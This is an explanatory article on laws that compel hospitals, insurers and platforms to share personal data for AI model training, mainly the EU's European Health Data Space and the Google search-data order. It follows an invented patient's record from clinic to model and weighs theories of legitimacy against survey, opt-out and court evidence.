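# Mandatory data sharing for model training and its effect on public legitimacy

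## What mandatory data sharing for model training means

Mandatory data sharing for model training means training artificial intelligence on personal records that a law requires an institution to supply. The institution, called the data holder, may be a hospital, a general practice, an insurer or a public agency. The people in the records gave their details for another reason, usually to get treatment or settle a bill. Lawyers call training on these records secondary use, because it uses data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Research on treatment records is also secondary use, and so is a company's use of those records to build a diagnostic program. A mandate is a legal duty on a data holder to make data available for secondary use.

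Most examples come from medicine, because health systems keep detailed records on whole populations. Taiwan and Germany built research databases from their health insurers' billing records, and there have been repeated disputes in England over the collection of patient records. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) establishes the European Health Data Space, which will extend a mandate to every EU country. It will apply in stages from March 2027.

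### One record, from clinic to model

Marta, an invented patient, is 61 and lives in an EU country a few years from now, when the rules on secondary use are in force. She sees her doctor because she gets short of breath on the stairs. The doctor writes a note, orders a blood test and prescribes a drug. All of this is primary use, because the clinic processes Marta's data to treat her.

The clinic then bills her insurer. The bill lists a date, a code for the diagnosis, a code for the service and, once she has been to the pharmacy, the drug. An insurer's collected billing records are called claims data. They leave out a lot, including anything the doctor suspected but did not code. Researchers value them because they cover Marta's care at every clinic, pharmacy and hospital that bills the insurer, and do the same for everyone else the insurer covers.

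The insurer sends the lines to a national database. On the way, software replaces Marta's name with a permanent code, so that a hospital stay next year can be linked to this prescription. The result is pseudonymised data, meaning records without direct identifiers that someone can still link back to a person using other information. How easily they can do so depends on which details remain. heise online's *GFF Lawsuit* reports a claim by the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a campaigning group suing over Germany's insurance database, that the transfer removes only the name and the day and month of birth. An expert opinion that the group commissioned from the cryptographer Dominique Schröder concludes that matching the data against other datasets could reveal who people are. The opinion comes from one side of a lawsuit, but matching datasets is a well-known way to identify people. A neighbour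 who knows Marta's year of birth and the dates of two hospital stays may need nothing else to find her records.

Anonymous data, by contrast, can no longer reasonably be used to identify a person. A count of how many women in their sixties in one region took a given drug is normally anonymous. European data protection law treats pseudonymised records as personal data but does not cover anonymous ones. A model that predicts what will happen to individual patients, however, has to learn from individual histories, which anonymisation tends to obscure. The European Union regulation makes anonymised data the default and allows pseudonymised data only where the applicant shows that anonymised data would not serve the purpose. The key that turns codes back into names stays with the authority or a trusted third party.

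A company wants to build software that warns doctors which patients are likely to be admitted to hospital with heart failure. It applies to the health data access body, the national authority that decides who may use health data under the European Health Data Space. The regulation permits health research, which includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms such as AI systems. If the authority approves the application, it issues a data permit, which makes the company a data user and specifies what data it may use, for what purpose, for how long, and which named people may use the data. The mandate then takes effect. The authority asks the database's operator for the records, and the operator must supply them, ordinarily within three months. The operator cannot refuse because it dislikes the company or its product.

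The company's engineers analyse the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they cannot take the records away. Under the regulation, only people named in the permit may enter, each under an individual identity, and the system logs what they do. Auditors inspect it regularly. The authority reviews anything the engineers want to take out and releases only data that are no longer personal. These controls address theft, leaks and snooping, but not whether Marta would like the company's product. They were also designed for tables and statistics, whereas this company wants to take out a trained model, and it is harder to check whether a model still contains traces of Marta's data than whether a spreadsheet does.

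Training is repetitive arithmetic. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. The computer puts Marta's history up to some date into the formula, which returns a probability, say 0.10, that she will go into hospital within a year. Her record shows that she did. The computer then calculates a penalty for the error, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what happened, here −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. It works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would shrink the penalty, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. With the new values, Marta's history might yield a probability of 0.11 and a penalty of 2.21. The computer repeats this over all the records, usually many times, until the predictions stop improving for patients whose records the engineers kept out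 of training. The company keeps the resulting parameters. Larger models that predict the next event in a patient's history, or the next word in a doctor's note, are trained in the same way.

### Who must share, and who may refuse

Marta's last decision in this chain was to see a doctor. That alone does not show whether anyone compelled her, because "mandatory" can mean that the data holder must share its records or that the person cannot keep her record out. Each can be true or false regardless of the other, which gives four possible arrangements.

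| | The person can refuse | The person gets no chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The holder decides whether to share** | A research cohort built on consent, such as UK Biobank | A hospital that shares records with a company under contract, without asking patients |
| **The holder must share** | The European Health Data Space | Germany's insurance research database |

UK Biobank holds health data and samples from about half a million volunteers in Britain, and the organisation that runs it decides which researchers may use them. A hospital that shares data under a contract also does so voluntarily, because it wants research, money or a better product, though its patients may never hear of it. Complaints about "forced" data sharing are sometimes about these contracts, which no law requires. The European Health Data Space regulation leaves contractual sharing between public and private bodies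 unchanged.

In the bottom row, the law requires the data holder to share. Under the European Health Data Space, people's data is included unless they opt out. Germany's statutory insurers, by contrast, pass on pseudonymised billing data for around 73 million people, and heise online reports that the insured cannot object. A federal agency runs the database, and the first successful applicants have had access since October 2025.

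The two kinds of compulsion address different problems. A duty on holders to share data is meant for institutions that withhold their records because of caution, cost or rivalry. The recitals of the European Union regulation note that much existing health data never becomes available for other purposes. Limits on refusal are meant to prevent gaps in the data, and the same recitals call for datasets that are as complete as possible. A government can want one remedy without the other, and people may likewise object to only one of them. A doctor who thinks that passing on notes breaks a confidence objects to the duty, and an opt-out for patients does not release the doctor from it. A patient who does not want a company to profit from her illness may be satisfied with an opt-out.

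The right to refuse is also stronger under an opt-in, which allows data to be used only after the person agrees, than under an opt-out. If only ten of 100 patients would fill in a form, five in favour of sharing and five against, an opt-out yields 95 records and an opt-in yields five, even though the patients' opinions are the same. The difference comes from the 90 who do nothing, whose silence could mean agreement, indifference or ignorance.

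The boundaries between the table's cells are not fixed either. The regulation requires holders to share data from biobanks, and from research cohorts once they have published their first results. An EU cohort similar to UK Biobank would therefore move from the top row to the bottom one, and an authority, rather than the cohort's managers, would decide on data requests. Member states may add stricter safeguards for biobanks and genetic data. They may also let certain public health bodies access the records of people who have opted out, which moves those people into the right-hand column for those bodies' purposes.

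### A duty outside medicine

Governments can impose the same kind of duty for reasons unrelated to research. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines access to anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. The duty has applied since 7 March 2024, according to the European Commission. The data matter because search engines improve by using records of which results satisfied earlier users, and Google has had far more users than any rival.

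Google's first offer shows how a data holder can meet a duty to share and still share very little. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical text in the previous 13 months. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), drawing on the Commission's reasoning, reports that Google's filters removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries. A small rival most needs the rare queries, since it seldom sees them itself. One company bought a licence and has so far taken only a small sample.

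On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision specifying what Google must do instead. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, describes the anonymisation method. Google removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, so that no one can readily tie two queries to one user. It leaves out queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms such as full names, street addresses or passwords. It then groups the rest so that every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others. Contracts forbid recipients to re-identify anyone or to combine the data with other datasets, and auditors check recipients before they get access and at least once a year afterwards. The data are anonymous only with respect to the person searching. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the query still contains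 Mbappé's name, and data protection law still applies to that.

AI companies benefit within limits. Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and fall outside the law, but the Commission decided that a chatbot with a search function counts as a search engine because it also retrieves and ranks web pages. A chatbot company may therefore use the data to improve the search component that supplies its chatbot with current facts, provided it has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and meets the other conditions. It may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models. The health regulation, by contrast, names the training of algorithms as a permitted purpose.

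Sharing must begin by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), but it is uncertain whether it will. Google appealed on 29 September 2026. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) summarizes Google's objection as being that the requirements lack adequate safeguards, user knowledge and consent. Google also asked the EU court in Luxembourg to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

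Google makes the same objections that patients' groups make about health records, and it has a commercial reason to do so. In April it announced that its security team had needed less than two hours to trace queries back to named users under the Commission's draft rules, which the Commission later revised. During the public consultation on the draft, Google's parent contacted more than 60 outside parties with its criticisms, and at least 30 of them then made submissions or approached the Commission. PPC Land reports that the parent company confirmed it had paid several respondents for taking part. More than 60 other hostile submissions were very short comments from individuals, some of whom seemed to think that the Commission itself would receive their searches. Resistance to a mandate can thus start with the data holder as well as with the people whose data would be shared, and a count of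 objections does not separate the two.

Supporters say that mandated access speeds up the development of useful AI, because models need large and complete sets of records and data holders release too few voluntarily. Critics say that mandates provoke a backlash, such as mass opt-outs, non-cooperation by professionals, lawsuits or withdrawal of the policy. They argue that this backlash weakens oversight, meaning the power and practical means of public bodies to examine, restrict and correct AI systems.

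## What legitimacy means here and how it is measured

Supporters and critics of mandates both make claims about legitimacy, the standing of a rule or an authority, and the word has three senses. A data-sharing scheme can be lawful, which courts decide. People can accept it, which shows in what they say and do. Or it can deserve acceptance, which is a moral judgment that neither a court nor a poll can settle. Critics who predict a backlash are predicting that people will stop accepting a scheme, which could happen even if the scheme is lawful and deserves acceptance.

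England's care.data programme, a plan to collect patients' records from general practices into a national database, was lawful but failed to win acceptance. A 2012 act gave a national body the power to collect the records, and practices had to supply them unless a patient opted out. In February 2014, within weeks of starting its publicity campaign, NHS England suspended the plan because patients and doctors objected. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, concluded that a parliamentary majority alone does not secure the trust of the people whose records are collected.

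People can also accept a practice they barely know exists. Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026) reviews more than 100 British sources and finds that support for using health records in research and planning often exceeds 85 percent. But in a 2023 survey of 7,100 people that it cites, 61 percent knew very little or nothing about what the NHS does with data. Only 16 percent had heard a great deal or a fair amount about how companies use health data, according to Understanding Patient Data's website. Someone who has never heard of an arrangement cannot have accepted it, though they may have accepted a general idea, such as research on NHS records. People can reasonably disagree about whether that covers a company training a model.

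A scheme's legal status can also change while public opinion hardly does. The Diplomat reports that Taiwan opened its national insurance database to researchers in 2000 without asking the insured or letting them refuse. A human rights association sued in 2012 and lost in 2017. In 2022, after little public protest, the Constitutional Court upheld research use in principle but objected that people could not opt out.

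The third sense covers schemes whose defenders do not rely on consent. In the German state of Saxony, the law requires doctors to report cancer cases to a registry, and a patient's objection restricts only the use of directly identifiable data. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* describes this scheme as resting on strong safeguards, including limits on what the registry collects and who may see it. It thus treats the registry as deserving acceptance because of how it works, whether or not patients would have agreed.

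### Social licence

Carter and colleagues explain the failure of care.data using the idea of a social licence, meaning public acceptance of a practice beyond what the law requires. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* recounts that the American sociologist Everett Hughes used the term in the 1950s for the approval that communities give to certain professions. Writers on corporate responsibility later applied it to mining, where a company can hold every permit and still face delays and new regulation if local people do not trust it.

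Research depends on trust in a similar way. People usually join a study because they trust the institution, expect it to protect them and believe the work is worthwhile, rather than because they have mastered the consent form. According to Carter and colleagues, care.data gave patients too little reason for such confidence. The leaflet went to households instead of named patients, looked like junk mail and contained no opt-out form. It explained the benefits but left out the small risk of re-identification. Patients expect general practitioners to keep confidences, but the scheme would have required GPs to pass on records every month. One of its stated aims was economic growth, which made the scheme harder to present as a public good.

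Carter and colleagues think that patients' ignorance of the details might have mattered little if they had been given sound reasons for trust. They propose three conditions for a licence: reciprocity, which begins with real two-way communication; non-exploitation; and service of the public good. Serving the public good can include making money if someone can hold the users of the data to account.

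The company that trains a heart failure model on Marta's billing records would have some trouble meeting the first two conditions. She may never learn that it has her data, and her insurer may later pay full price for the product. Charging the company more for access would not fix this under the European Health Data Space, which limits fees to covering costs. Researchers have suggested discounts on the resulting products instead. The third condition depends on whether the model helps patients and whether anyone outside the company can check that it does.

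The concept of a social licence invites circular reasoning. Nobody issues one, so observers tend to infer from protest that it is missing, then cite its absence to explain the protest. Carter and colleagues partly avoid this by stating conditions that someone could check beforehand. They also require only a process and a result that reasonable citizens could recognise as defensible, not unanimity. That standard belongs to the third sense of legitimacy as much as to the second, and a scheme could meet it and still face a revolt.

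### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which the norms of the setting that information came from determine whether its flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which was hard to condemn under older theories. In this theory, privacy means that information flows appropriately, and secrecy is one special case. For example, a patient loses no privacy by describing her symptoms to a doctor.

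Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes (the "transmission principle"). Comparing an old flow with a new one on these features shows what has changed.

| | Marta's consultation | Training the company's model |
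|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Marta | Marta, among millions of others |
| **Sender** | Marta | The operator of the insurance database |
| **Recipient** | Her doctor | The company's engineers |
| **Information** | Symptoms and medical history | Coded diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions |
| **Transmission principle** | In confidence, for her care | Required by law, unless she opts out |

Only the subject stays the same, so the theory counts the new flow as a violation at first sight. Legal compulsion does not by itself make the flow appropriate or inappropriate. Nissenbaum lists "required by law" as a possible transmission principle, and her examples of appropriate flows include taxpayers who must report their earnings to the tax authority.

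The analysis then compares the new flow with the old norm on three grounds. The first is the interests of everyone affected: future patients may gain earlier treatment, the company gains a product, and Marta bears a small risk of exposure. The second is ethical and political values, such as fairness and autonomy. The third is the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can favour disclosure, and Nissenbaum accepts that public health officials may sometimes need infection data against a patient's wishes.

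A tool that detects heart failure early serves the purpose of medicine, so the company's case looks strong unless the mandate makes patients guarded. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam interviewed 16 experts on the European Health Data Space for *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025). Several feared that patients would become guarded, and one expected some people to avoid care altogether. These are predictions by people who work on the policy, and the study did not measure patients' behavior.

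The five features leave out what the recipient does with the data. The same company could receive the same records under the same law and build either a warning system for doctors or a tool for targeting drug advertisements. Nissenbaum has increasingly come to think that use should be another feature. Data permits already include this feature because they name the purpose.

Critics object that a theory based on existing norms will excuse bad practices once they are familiar, an argument that *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) takes up. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms get only the benefit of the doubt, and she concedes that some may reflect the interests of the powerful. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that where no norm exists, the theory may not determine whether an information flow is appropriate. It is hard to name any settled expectation, for example, about whether a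 company may train a commercial model on old hospital bills. In such cases Nissenbaum would judge the flow directly by interests, values and purposes, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

### What surveys find

Surveys come closest to measuring acceptance directly, but small changes in the question can change the results a lot. In May 2026 the polling company Kantar surveyed 1,279 UK adults aged 16 and over for Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. Some 89 percent were comfortable with the use of their own health data, though 49 percent said this depended on the situation. Only 35 percent supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools.

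King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) has the most direct question on model training. Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults online between 24 and 30 March 2026, split them into two groups, and asked how comfortable they were with their NHS records being used to "train AI tools that could benefit future patients". Of those told that the data would not identify them personally, 40 percent were comfortable and 36 percent uncomfortable. Of those told that it could identify them, 33 percent were comfortable and 47 percent uncomfortable. Men were more comfortable than women by 17 percentage points in both groups.

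Both versions mention a benefit to patients but not a company, a legal duty to share or a right to refuse. Pseudonymised data, which most individual-level training would use, falls between the two descriptions. The result therefore does not measure how many people would accept a mandate for commercial training, and the missing details could raise or lower the figure.

An older poll of 7,200 people, commissioned by the British charity the Health Foundation, had a much higher result. The Independent reported that 75 percent supported sharing some of their personal health data to help the NHS use AI. Respondents could take "some" to mean they could hold back whatever worried them. The answer options matter too. In a 2024 NHS England survey that offered only agreement or disagreement, 83 percent trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure. In the May 2026 tracker, which also let respondents say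 they were unsure, 52 percent were confident in the protections and 27 percent chose "unsure". About a fifth answered negatively in both. The tracker can still show change over time because its question stayed the same. Confidence fell from 58 percent in July 2025 to 52 percent in May 2026.

Support varies most with who will use the data. *Sharing health data for research purposes* reports a June 2022 telephone survey of 1,308 German adults about which organisations they would give access to health data for research. The British tracker measured support for the NHS working with various partners, so the levels are not comparable between the columns, but the order within each column is informative.

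| User of the data | Germany, 2022: would give access | UK, May 2026: support the partnership |
|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 91% for German ones, 51% for those worldwide | 46% |
| **Government health research agencies** | 86% | – |
| **Charities** | – | 44% |
| **Drug companies** | 30% | 42% |
| **Technology companies** | – | 35% |

Germans distinguished between public bodies and drug companies, and between their own universities and foreign ones. The British gaps are narrower, but they widened when a question named a particular kind of firm. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 2,097 adults for the campaign group Eko, 76 percent found it unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patients' data for the NHS. Public bodies are not always trusted either. In the 2023 survey, 69 percent trusted their general practice with their data and 34 percent trusted the national government.

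Distrust of companies is often conditional. Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) ran eight focus groups in the UK for *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*. Participants doubted that anonymisation would hold for rare conditions or linked datasets, and they saw companies as driven by profit. But they would accept a company's involvement if the benefit to patients was clear.

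The effect of an opt-out is less clear. The King's College London researchers varied whether the data could identify people, but not whether people could refuse. Elsewhere they found that between 58 and 63 percent wanted notice and an opt-out for four uses of AI in their own care, rather than in model training. In the British tracker, 31 percent wanted more choice or control over how their data is used. In *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, one of two patient focus groups would accept an opt-out system on a few general conditions, while the other attached strict ones. These findings show a demand for choice, but not how many opponents an opt-out would win over.

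### What an opt-out rate leaves out

Governments like opt-out rates because they measure behavior rather than survey answers. But the rate counts only people who know they can opt out, want to, and complete the procedure. In the May 2026 tracker, 36 percent did not know they could opt out and 21 percent were unsure, which leaves about 43 percent who knew. England's recorded opt-out rate at the end of that month was 5.6 percent. If everyone who knew and wanted to opt out had managed it, 13 percent of those who knew wanted to (0.056 ÷ 0.43). If only half had managed it, the share would be 26 percent, and if a quarter had, 52 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the tracker covers the whole UK and the recorded rate covers only England. Still, the same low rate could mean that either a small minority or a majority of informed people wanted to opt out.

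Asking people whether they have opted out does not solve the problem. In the tracker, 27 percent thought they had. England's other ways to restrict the use of records explain part of the gap between reported and recorded opt-outs, but probably not all of it. People who reported opting out were also more confident than average in the NHS's data security and more supportive of using data for digital tools. Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects informed caution more than opposition.

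Confusion about opting out would explain the figures at least as well. The tracker reports that 41 percent of people who are comfortable with the use of their data have opted out. This must refer to the 40 percent who are comfortable without conditions, because 41 percent of the full 89 percent would exceed the total who report opting out. So about 16 percent of the sample are fully comfortable yet report having opted out, and they account for some 60 percent of all reported opt-outs. Some may have had a narrow reason, but it seems likelier that many were mistaken about having opted out. Women also reported fewer opt-outs than men, although the official register shows more opt-outs among women.

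A rise in the opt-out rate is also hard to interpret. A third of respondents recalled news about Palantir, the American company that supplies an NHS data platform. Of these, 41 percent said the news made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29 percent said it did not. They were almost evenly split on whether they supported using patient data. Yet NHS England classes the platform as direct care, so the national data opt-out does not currently apply to it. Someone who opts out in protest at Palantir therefore withdraws their records from research and planning but leaves them on the platform.

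The people who run an opt-out also influence how many people use it. For *The European Health Data Space* (2026), researchers at Ghent University and the University of Amsterdam interviewed 27 experts from 23 European countries between March and August 2024. Most worked for national health institutes or health data agencies. Many welcomed the opt-out as a sign of respect for citizens, but some feared that too much publicity would lead many people to refuse. One wanted the opt-out to be accessible but "not too much in your face either". Another objected that people don't really have a right if they never hear about it. Where officials limit publicity, a low opt-out rate partly reflects that decision.

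The experts also stressed that citizens would need to see some benefit in return, and some worried that drug companies would gain more than the public. These interviews are evidence of officials' expectations, not of public opinion. The researchers interviewed no one as a citizen, Western Europeans were over-represented, and the regulation was still changing at the time. The researchers also warn that experts tend to assume people mainly fear re-identification, whereas other studies have found that people object to certain uses even of anonymous data.

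### Lawsuits and professional refusal

A lawsuit can establish whether a scheme is lawful, but it is weak evidence of how many people object. The Taiwanese case began when the authorities refused a few citizens' request to withhold their data, and it depended on an association willing to litigate for a decade. Without that association, the database would have looked uncontested. Courts also decide on rights, and a single claimant can have a right even if everyone else opposes it. The litigant may even be the data holder, as in Google's appeal.

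Refusal by doctors is more telling because they understand the records and have their patients' trust, but their motives can be unclear. A doctor may refuse because the scheme breaks a confidence or because the practice has no time to explain it to patients. According to *The European Health Data Space*, British practitioners who rejected one data-sharing plan cited their workload. Compliance does not mean approval either, since a mandate makes refusal harder. Under care.data, general practices had a contractual duty to hand over the records. Doctors' opposition also affects the other measures. One of the experts described a country where physicians campaigned against an electronic record system and more patients opted out than the authorities had expected. Counting the doctors' refusal and the opt-outs as separate signs of public hostility would count some of the same objection twice.

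Public deliberation comes closest to testing whether a scheme deserves acceptance. A small group hears the evidence, questions specialists and reaches a judgment, so its members at least respond to the scheme itself. NHS England has used it to examine its opt-outs, which it acknowledges are complex and can be confusing. Understanding Patient Data reports that people who learn more about the use of health data often become more supportive, but also more aware of the risks and more insistent on having a say. But participants are typically unrepresentative of the population, and by the end they know far more than the public whose cooperation a mandate needs.

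## What the European Health Data Space requires of data holders and patients

The European Health Data Space became law in March 2025, but hospitals do not yet have to share records under it. Article 105 of the European Union regulation sets the dates. The general provisions apply from 26 March 2027. By that day, each member state must tell the Commission which health data access bodies it has chosen. The duty to supply data for secondary use starts on 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data and on 26 March 2031 for the rest.

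Officials are working out what the text means in practice. DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space*, last updated in March 2026, gives the preliminary views of the Commission's health department. In *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for health ministries and public agencies, advise the new national authorities on the right to opt out. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the regulation authoritatively.

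### Who must supply data, and which data

Under the regulation, a data holder is broadly any organisation in health or care that decides why and how it processes people's health data. This includes hospitals, insurers, care homes, research institutes, and the makers of medical devices or wellness apps. A firm that only runs a hospital's records software is not a holder, because the hospital makes those decisions. A developer also doesn't have to supply anything if its app keeps all the data on the user's phone, where the developer cannot access it.

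Individuals and microenterprises are exempt from the duty to share data unless national law extends it to them. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, so many small medical practices may be exempt. England's care.data programme, by contrast, depended on general practices.

Article 51 lists 17 categories of data. The main ones are these:

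| Data | Examples | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient records** | Diagnoses, medication lists, X-ray images | March 2029 |
| **Administrative data** | Insurance claims, dispensed drugs | March 2029 |
| **Registries** | Records of particular diseases, deaths, drugs or devices | March 2029 |
| **Devices and wellness apps** | Pacemaker readings, fitness data that reach the developer | March 2029 |
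| **Biobanks** | Data about stored samples, but not the samples | March 2029 |
| **Genetic and other molecular data** | Genome sequences, protein measurements | March 2031 |
| **Clinical trials** | Results for participants in completed trials | March 2031 |
| **Research cohorts and surveys** | Data from studies that have published first results | March 2031 |
| **Influences on health** | Smoking, alcohol use, social circumstances | March 2031 |

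The duty covers existing electronic records as well as new ones. If Marta's hospital has digital notes from her pregnancy in the 1990s, it must supply them, although nobody could have told her about the mandate at the time.

Trade secrets do not exempt a data holder from the duty to share data. A device maker must still declare the data and explain which parts need protection. The health data access body then chooses the safeguards, such as a contract between the maker and the data user. The body also decides whether any safeguard would prevent a serious breach, and it must refuse access if none would.

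Holders must also describe their datasets for a public catalogue and check the descriptions at least once a year. They have three months after a request arrives to supply the data, and the authority may extend this deadline by up to three months. They may recover their costs, but under the recitals they should not use tactics that discourage researchers, such as insisting on a share of the authorship.

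A holder that misses the deadline, or withholds data to obstruct their use, faces a penalty for each day of delay. Breaches of a holder's duties can also bring a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. After repeated breaches, the authority can bar the holder from applying for data held by others for up to five years, during which it must still supply its own. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can receive the larger fines. A country that exempts its public hospitals from these fines could still impose the daily penalties on them.

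### Permitted and banned uses

Article 53 limits secondary use to six purposes. Only public bodies, or contractors working for them, may use the data for public health, policymaking and regulation, or official statistics. Other applicants may use the data for teaching, scientific research, or improving care using other patients' records. Research includes product development and the training and testing of algorithms, and according to DG SANTE, companies of any size can conduct such research.

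The research must relate to health or care and aim to benefit people such as patients, health professionals and administrators. The recitals mention algorithms that could be used in healthcare. A company that wanted doctors' notes only to improve a general chatbot would struggle to qualify, because it would have to show that it had a health purpose and needed the notes for it.

The recitals also express a hope for new products at "affordable and fair prices". The criteria for a permit do not mention price, however, so an authority has no clear ground for refusing a company that plans to charge high prices. The regulation therefore leaves Carter and colleagues' condition of non-exploitation largely to the market and national health budgets.

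Article 54 bans using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set insurance premiums or loan conditions, to choose between job applicants, or to advertise. It also bans using the data to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons. Police and courts cannot apply for data through this system, but they keep their existing powers.

The regulation also bans activities that conflict with national ethics rules. Recital 62 excludes ethics rules about consent and opting out, so a country cannot use this ban to reintroduce a consent requirement.

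Misusing data carries heavier fines than withholding it. A data user who uses data for a banned purpose, takes personal data out of the secure processing environment or tries to re-identify someone can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### From application to permit

Under Article 67, an applicant must explain what it wants to do, what benefit it expects and which data it needs. It must name the people who would have access and justify any request for pseudonymised data. It must also specify the software and computing power it needs, which matters for AI because training must run inside the secure processing environment. The applicant may ask to bring its own datasets into that environment.

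One application can cover several countries. Each country's authority decides on the data in its own territory, though it may accept another authority's permit. Member states may designate experienced data holders as "trusted". A trusted holder assesses the application, and the authority makes the final decision.

Article 68 gives the authority little freedom. It checks that the purpose is on the list, that the data are necessary and proportionate, that the applicant has the right expertise and that the safeguards are adequate. It must issue the permit if the application meets every requirement and poses no serious security risk, and must refuse if the application fails any requirement. Public acceptance of the project is not a criterion. A country that requires an ethics review can add some judgment at that point, and a busy authority may handle applications from public institutions before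 those from companies.

The authority has three months to decide, or six with an extension. A permit lasts only as long as the project needs, up to ten years, and the user can extend it once by up to ten more. The authority must publish each application it receives, and then its decision and reasons within 30 working days.

Data users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work. That would let outsiders check whether the data helped anyone, but the regulation's large fines don't cover late or missing publication. The authority could still revoke the permit or exclude the user for up to five years, and member states may set their own penalties. How seriously companies take the duty will probably depend on whether authorities are willing to use these powers.

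Under Article 73, the authority must admit only named people to the secure processing environment and keep logs of their access for at least a year. It must store the personal data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the Commission has recognised as adequate, and delete the data from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

### Applicants from outside the EU

An applicant based outside the EU, such as a British university, can apply only if the Commission has formally recognised that its country gives EU applicants access to health data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. From March 2035, a country can also qualify by joining HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national authorities, if it offers EU users equivalent access.

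Eligibility depends on where the applicant is based, regardless of who owns it, so the European subsidiary of an American company could apparently apply like any other EU firm. Staff abroad could see the records only if the permit named them and the transfer complied with data protection law and any limits that member states add. But the subsidiary could share with its parent results that contain no personal data. The regulation provides for extra protection when such results concern so few people that someone might later identify them. These rules control the movement of records, and would not satisfy a patient who objects to American ownership itself.

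### The right to opt out

Article 71 gives everyone the right to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to change their mind later. Every member state must provide an accessible way to do both. The right is stronger than the ordinary right to object under EU data protection law, which requires a reason connected to the person's own situation and can sometimes be overridden by an organisation. No hospital or company can override an opt-out. Data protection authorities enforce the right and can impose fines.

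Member states may, however, pass laws that open the records of people who have opted out. These laws can allow access only for public health, policymaking, statistics or research "for important reasons of public interest", which could include research on rare diseases. The applicant must be a public health body or an organisation working for a public authority, and must show that it cannot get the data another way in time. A drug company could not use the exception for its own project, but it might be able to if a public authority commissioned the work.

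An opt-out applies only to permits that an authority approves afterwards. DG SANTE explains that if a patient's data disappeared between two runs of the same analysis, the results would differ and nobody could check the first run. Someone who opts out the day after an authority approves a ten-year permit may therefore stay in that dataset for ten years, or twenty if an extension counts as the same permit, which the regulation leaves unclear. A late opt-out also doesn't affect a model that the permit holder has already trained. Someone who cancels an opt-out makes all their records available for future permits, including records from the years when they had opted out.

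The right to opt out applies only to data that pass through the European Health Data Space. Doctors must still report notifiable diseases, and cancer registries that operate under national law can continue as before. A hospital may still share records with a company by contract, subject to data protection law, so a company could obtain Marta's records even after she opts out. The opt-out also applies only in the country where she makes it. If Marta receives treatment in a second EU country, she must opt out there separately.

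Countries may let people refuse some uses of their data while allowing others. Misek and colleagues give examples such as separate choices for genetic data, for particular data holders or for research and policymaking. This could matter a lot to people like the Germans surveyed in 2022, who were far more willing to share data with their own universities than with drug companies. A single opt-out makes them accept or refuse all users. But every extra option adds work for the authorities and another decision for patients, so the guideline recommends a small number of meaningful choices.

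### Running the opt-out

The regulation leaves member states to set up the opt-out system. An authority has to know who had opted out on the day it issued each permit, so Misek and colleagues call for a register that keeps a dated history. They accept a daily update instead of a live check. On their reading, an opt-out takes effect when the system records it, so a patient who mails a paper form is not protected until the form is recorded. They suggest opening the register before the first applications for data arrive, for example a month earlier.

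A parent or guardian decides for a child, and that decision stays in place when the child grows up. The guideline suggests writing to young people once to tell them about the choice. It also assumes that an opt-out continues after death, unless national law provides otherwise.

Nobody has to notify patients individually that a company is using their data. Authorities must publish who has received which datasets and why, but patients have to look this up themselves. People who opt out will be able to see their opt-out status, but not a list of the projects that excluded their records.

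The guideline advises authorities to stay neutral when they tell people about opting out, and not to present it as undesirable. It also advises them to explain that widespread opt-outs could slow scientific progress, and says that secondary use should become "the norm rather than the exception". An authority could honestly follow both pieces of advice in one leaflet, but one whose purpose is to make data available has a reason to lean towards persuasion, as did the officials who told researchers that they feared too much publicity for the opt-out.

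### Records that no longer carry an identity

An opt-out works only if someone can find the person's records. The opt-out in Article 71 applies where a person's data "can be identified in a dataset", and the article does not require holders to keep or collect identifying details just to honour a refusal.

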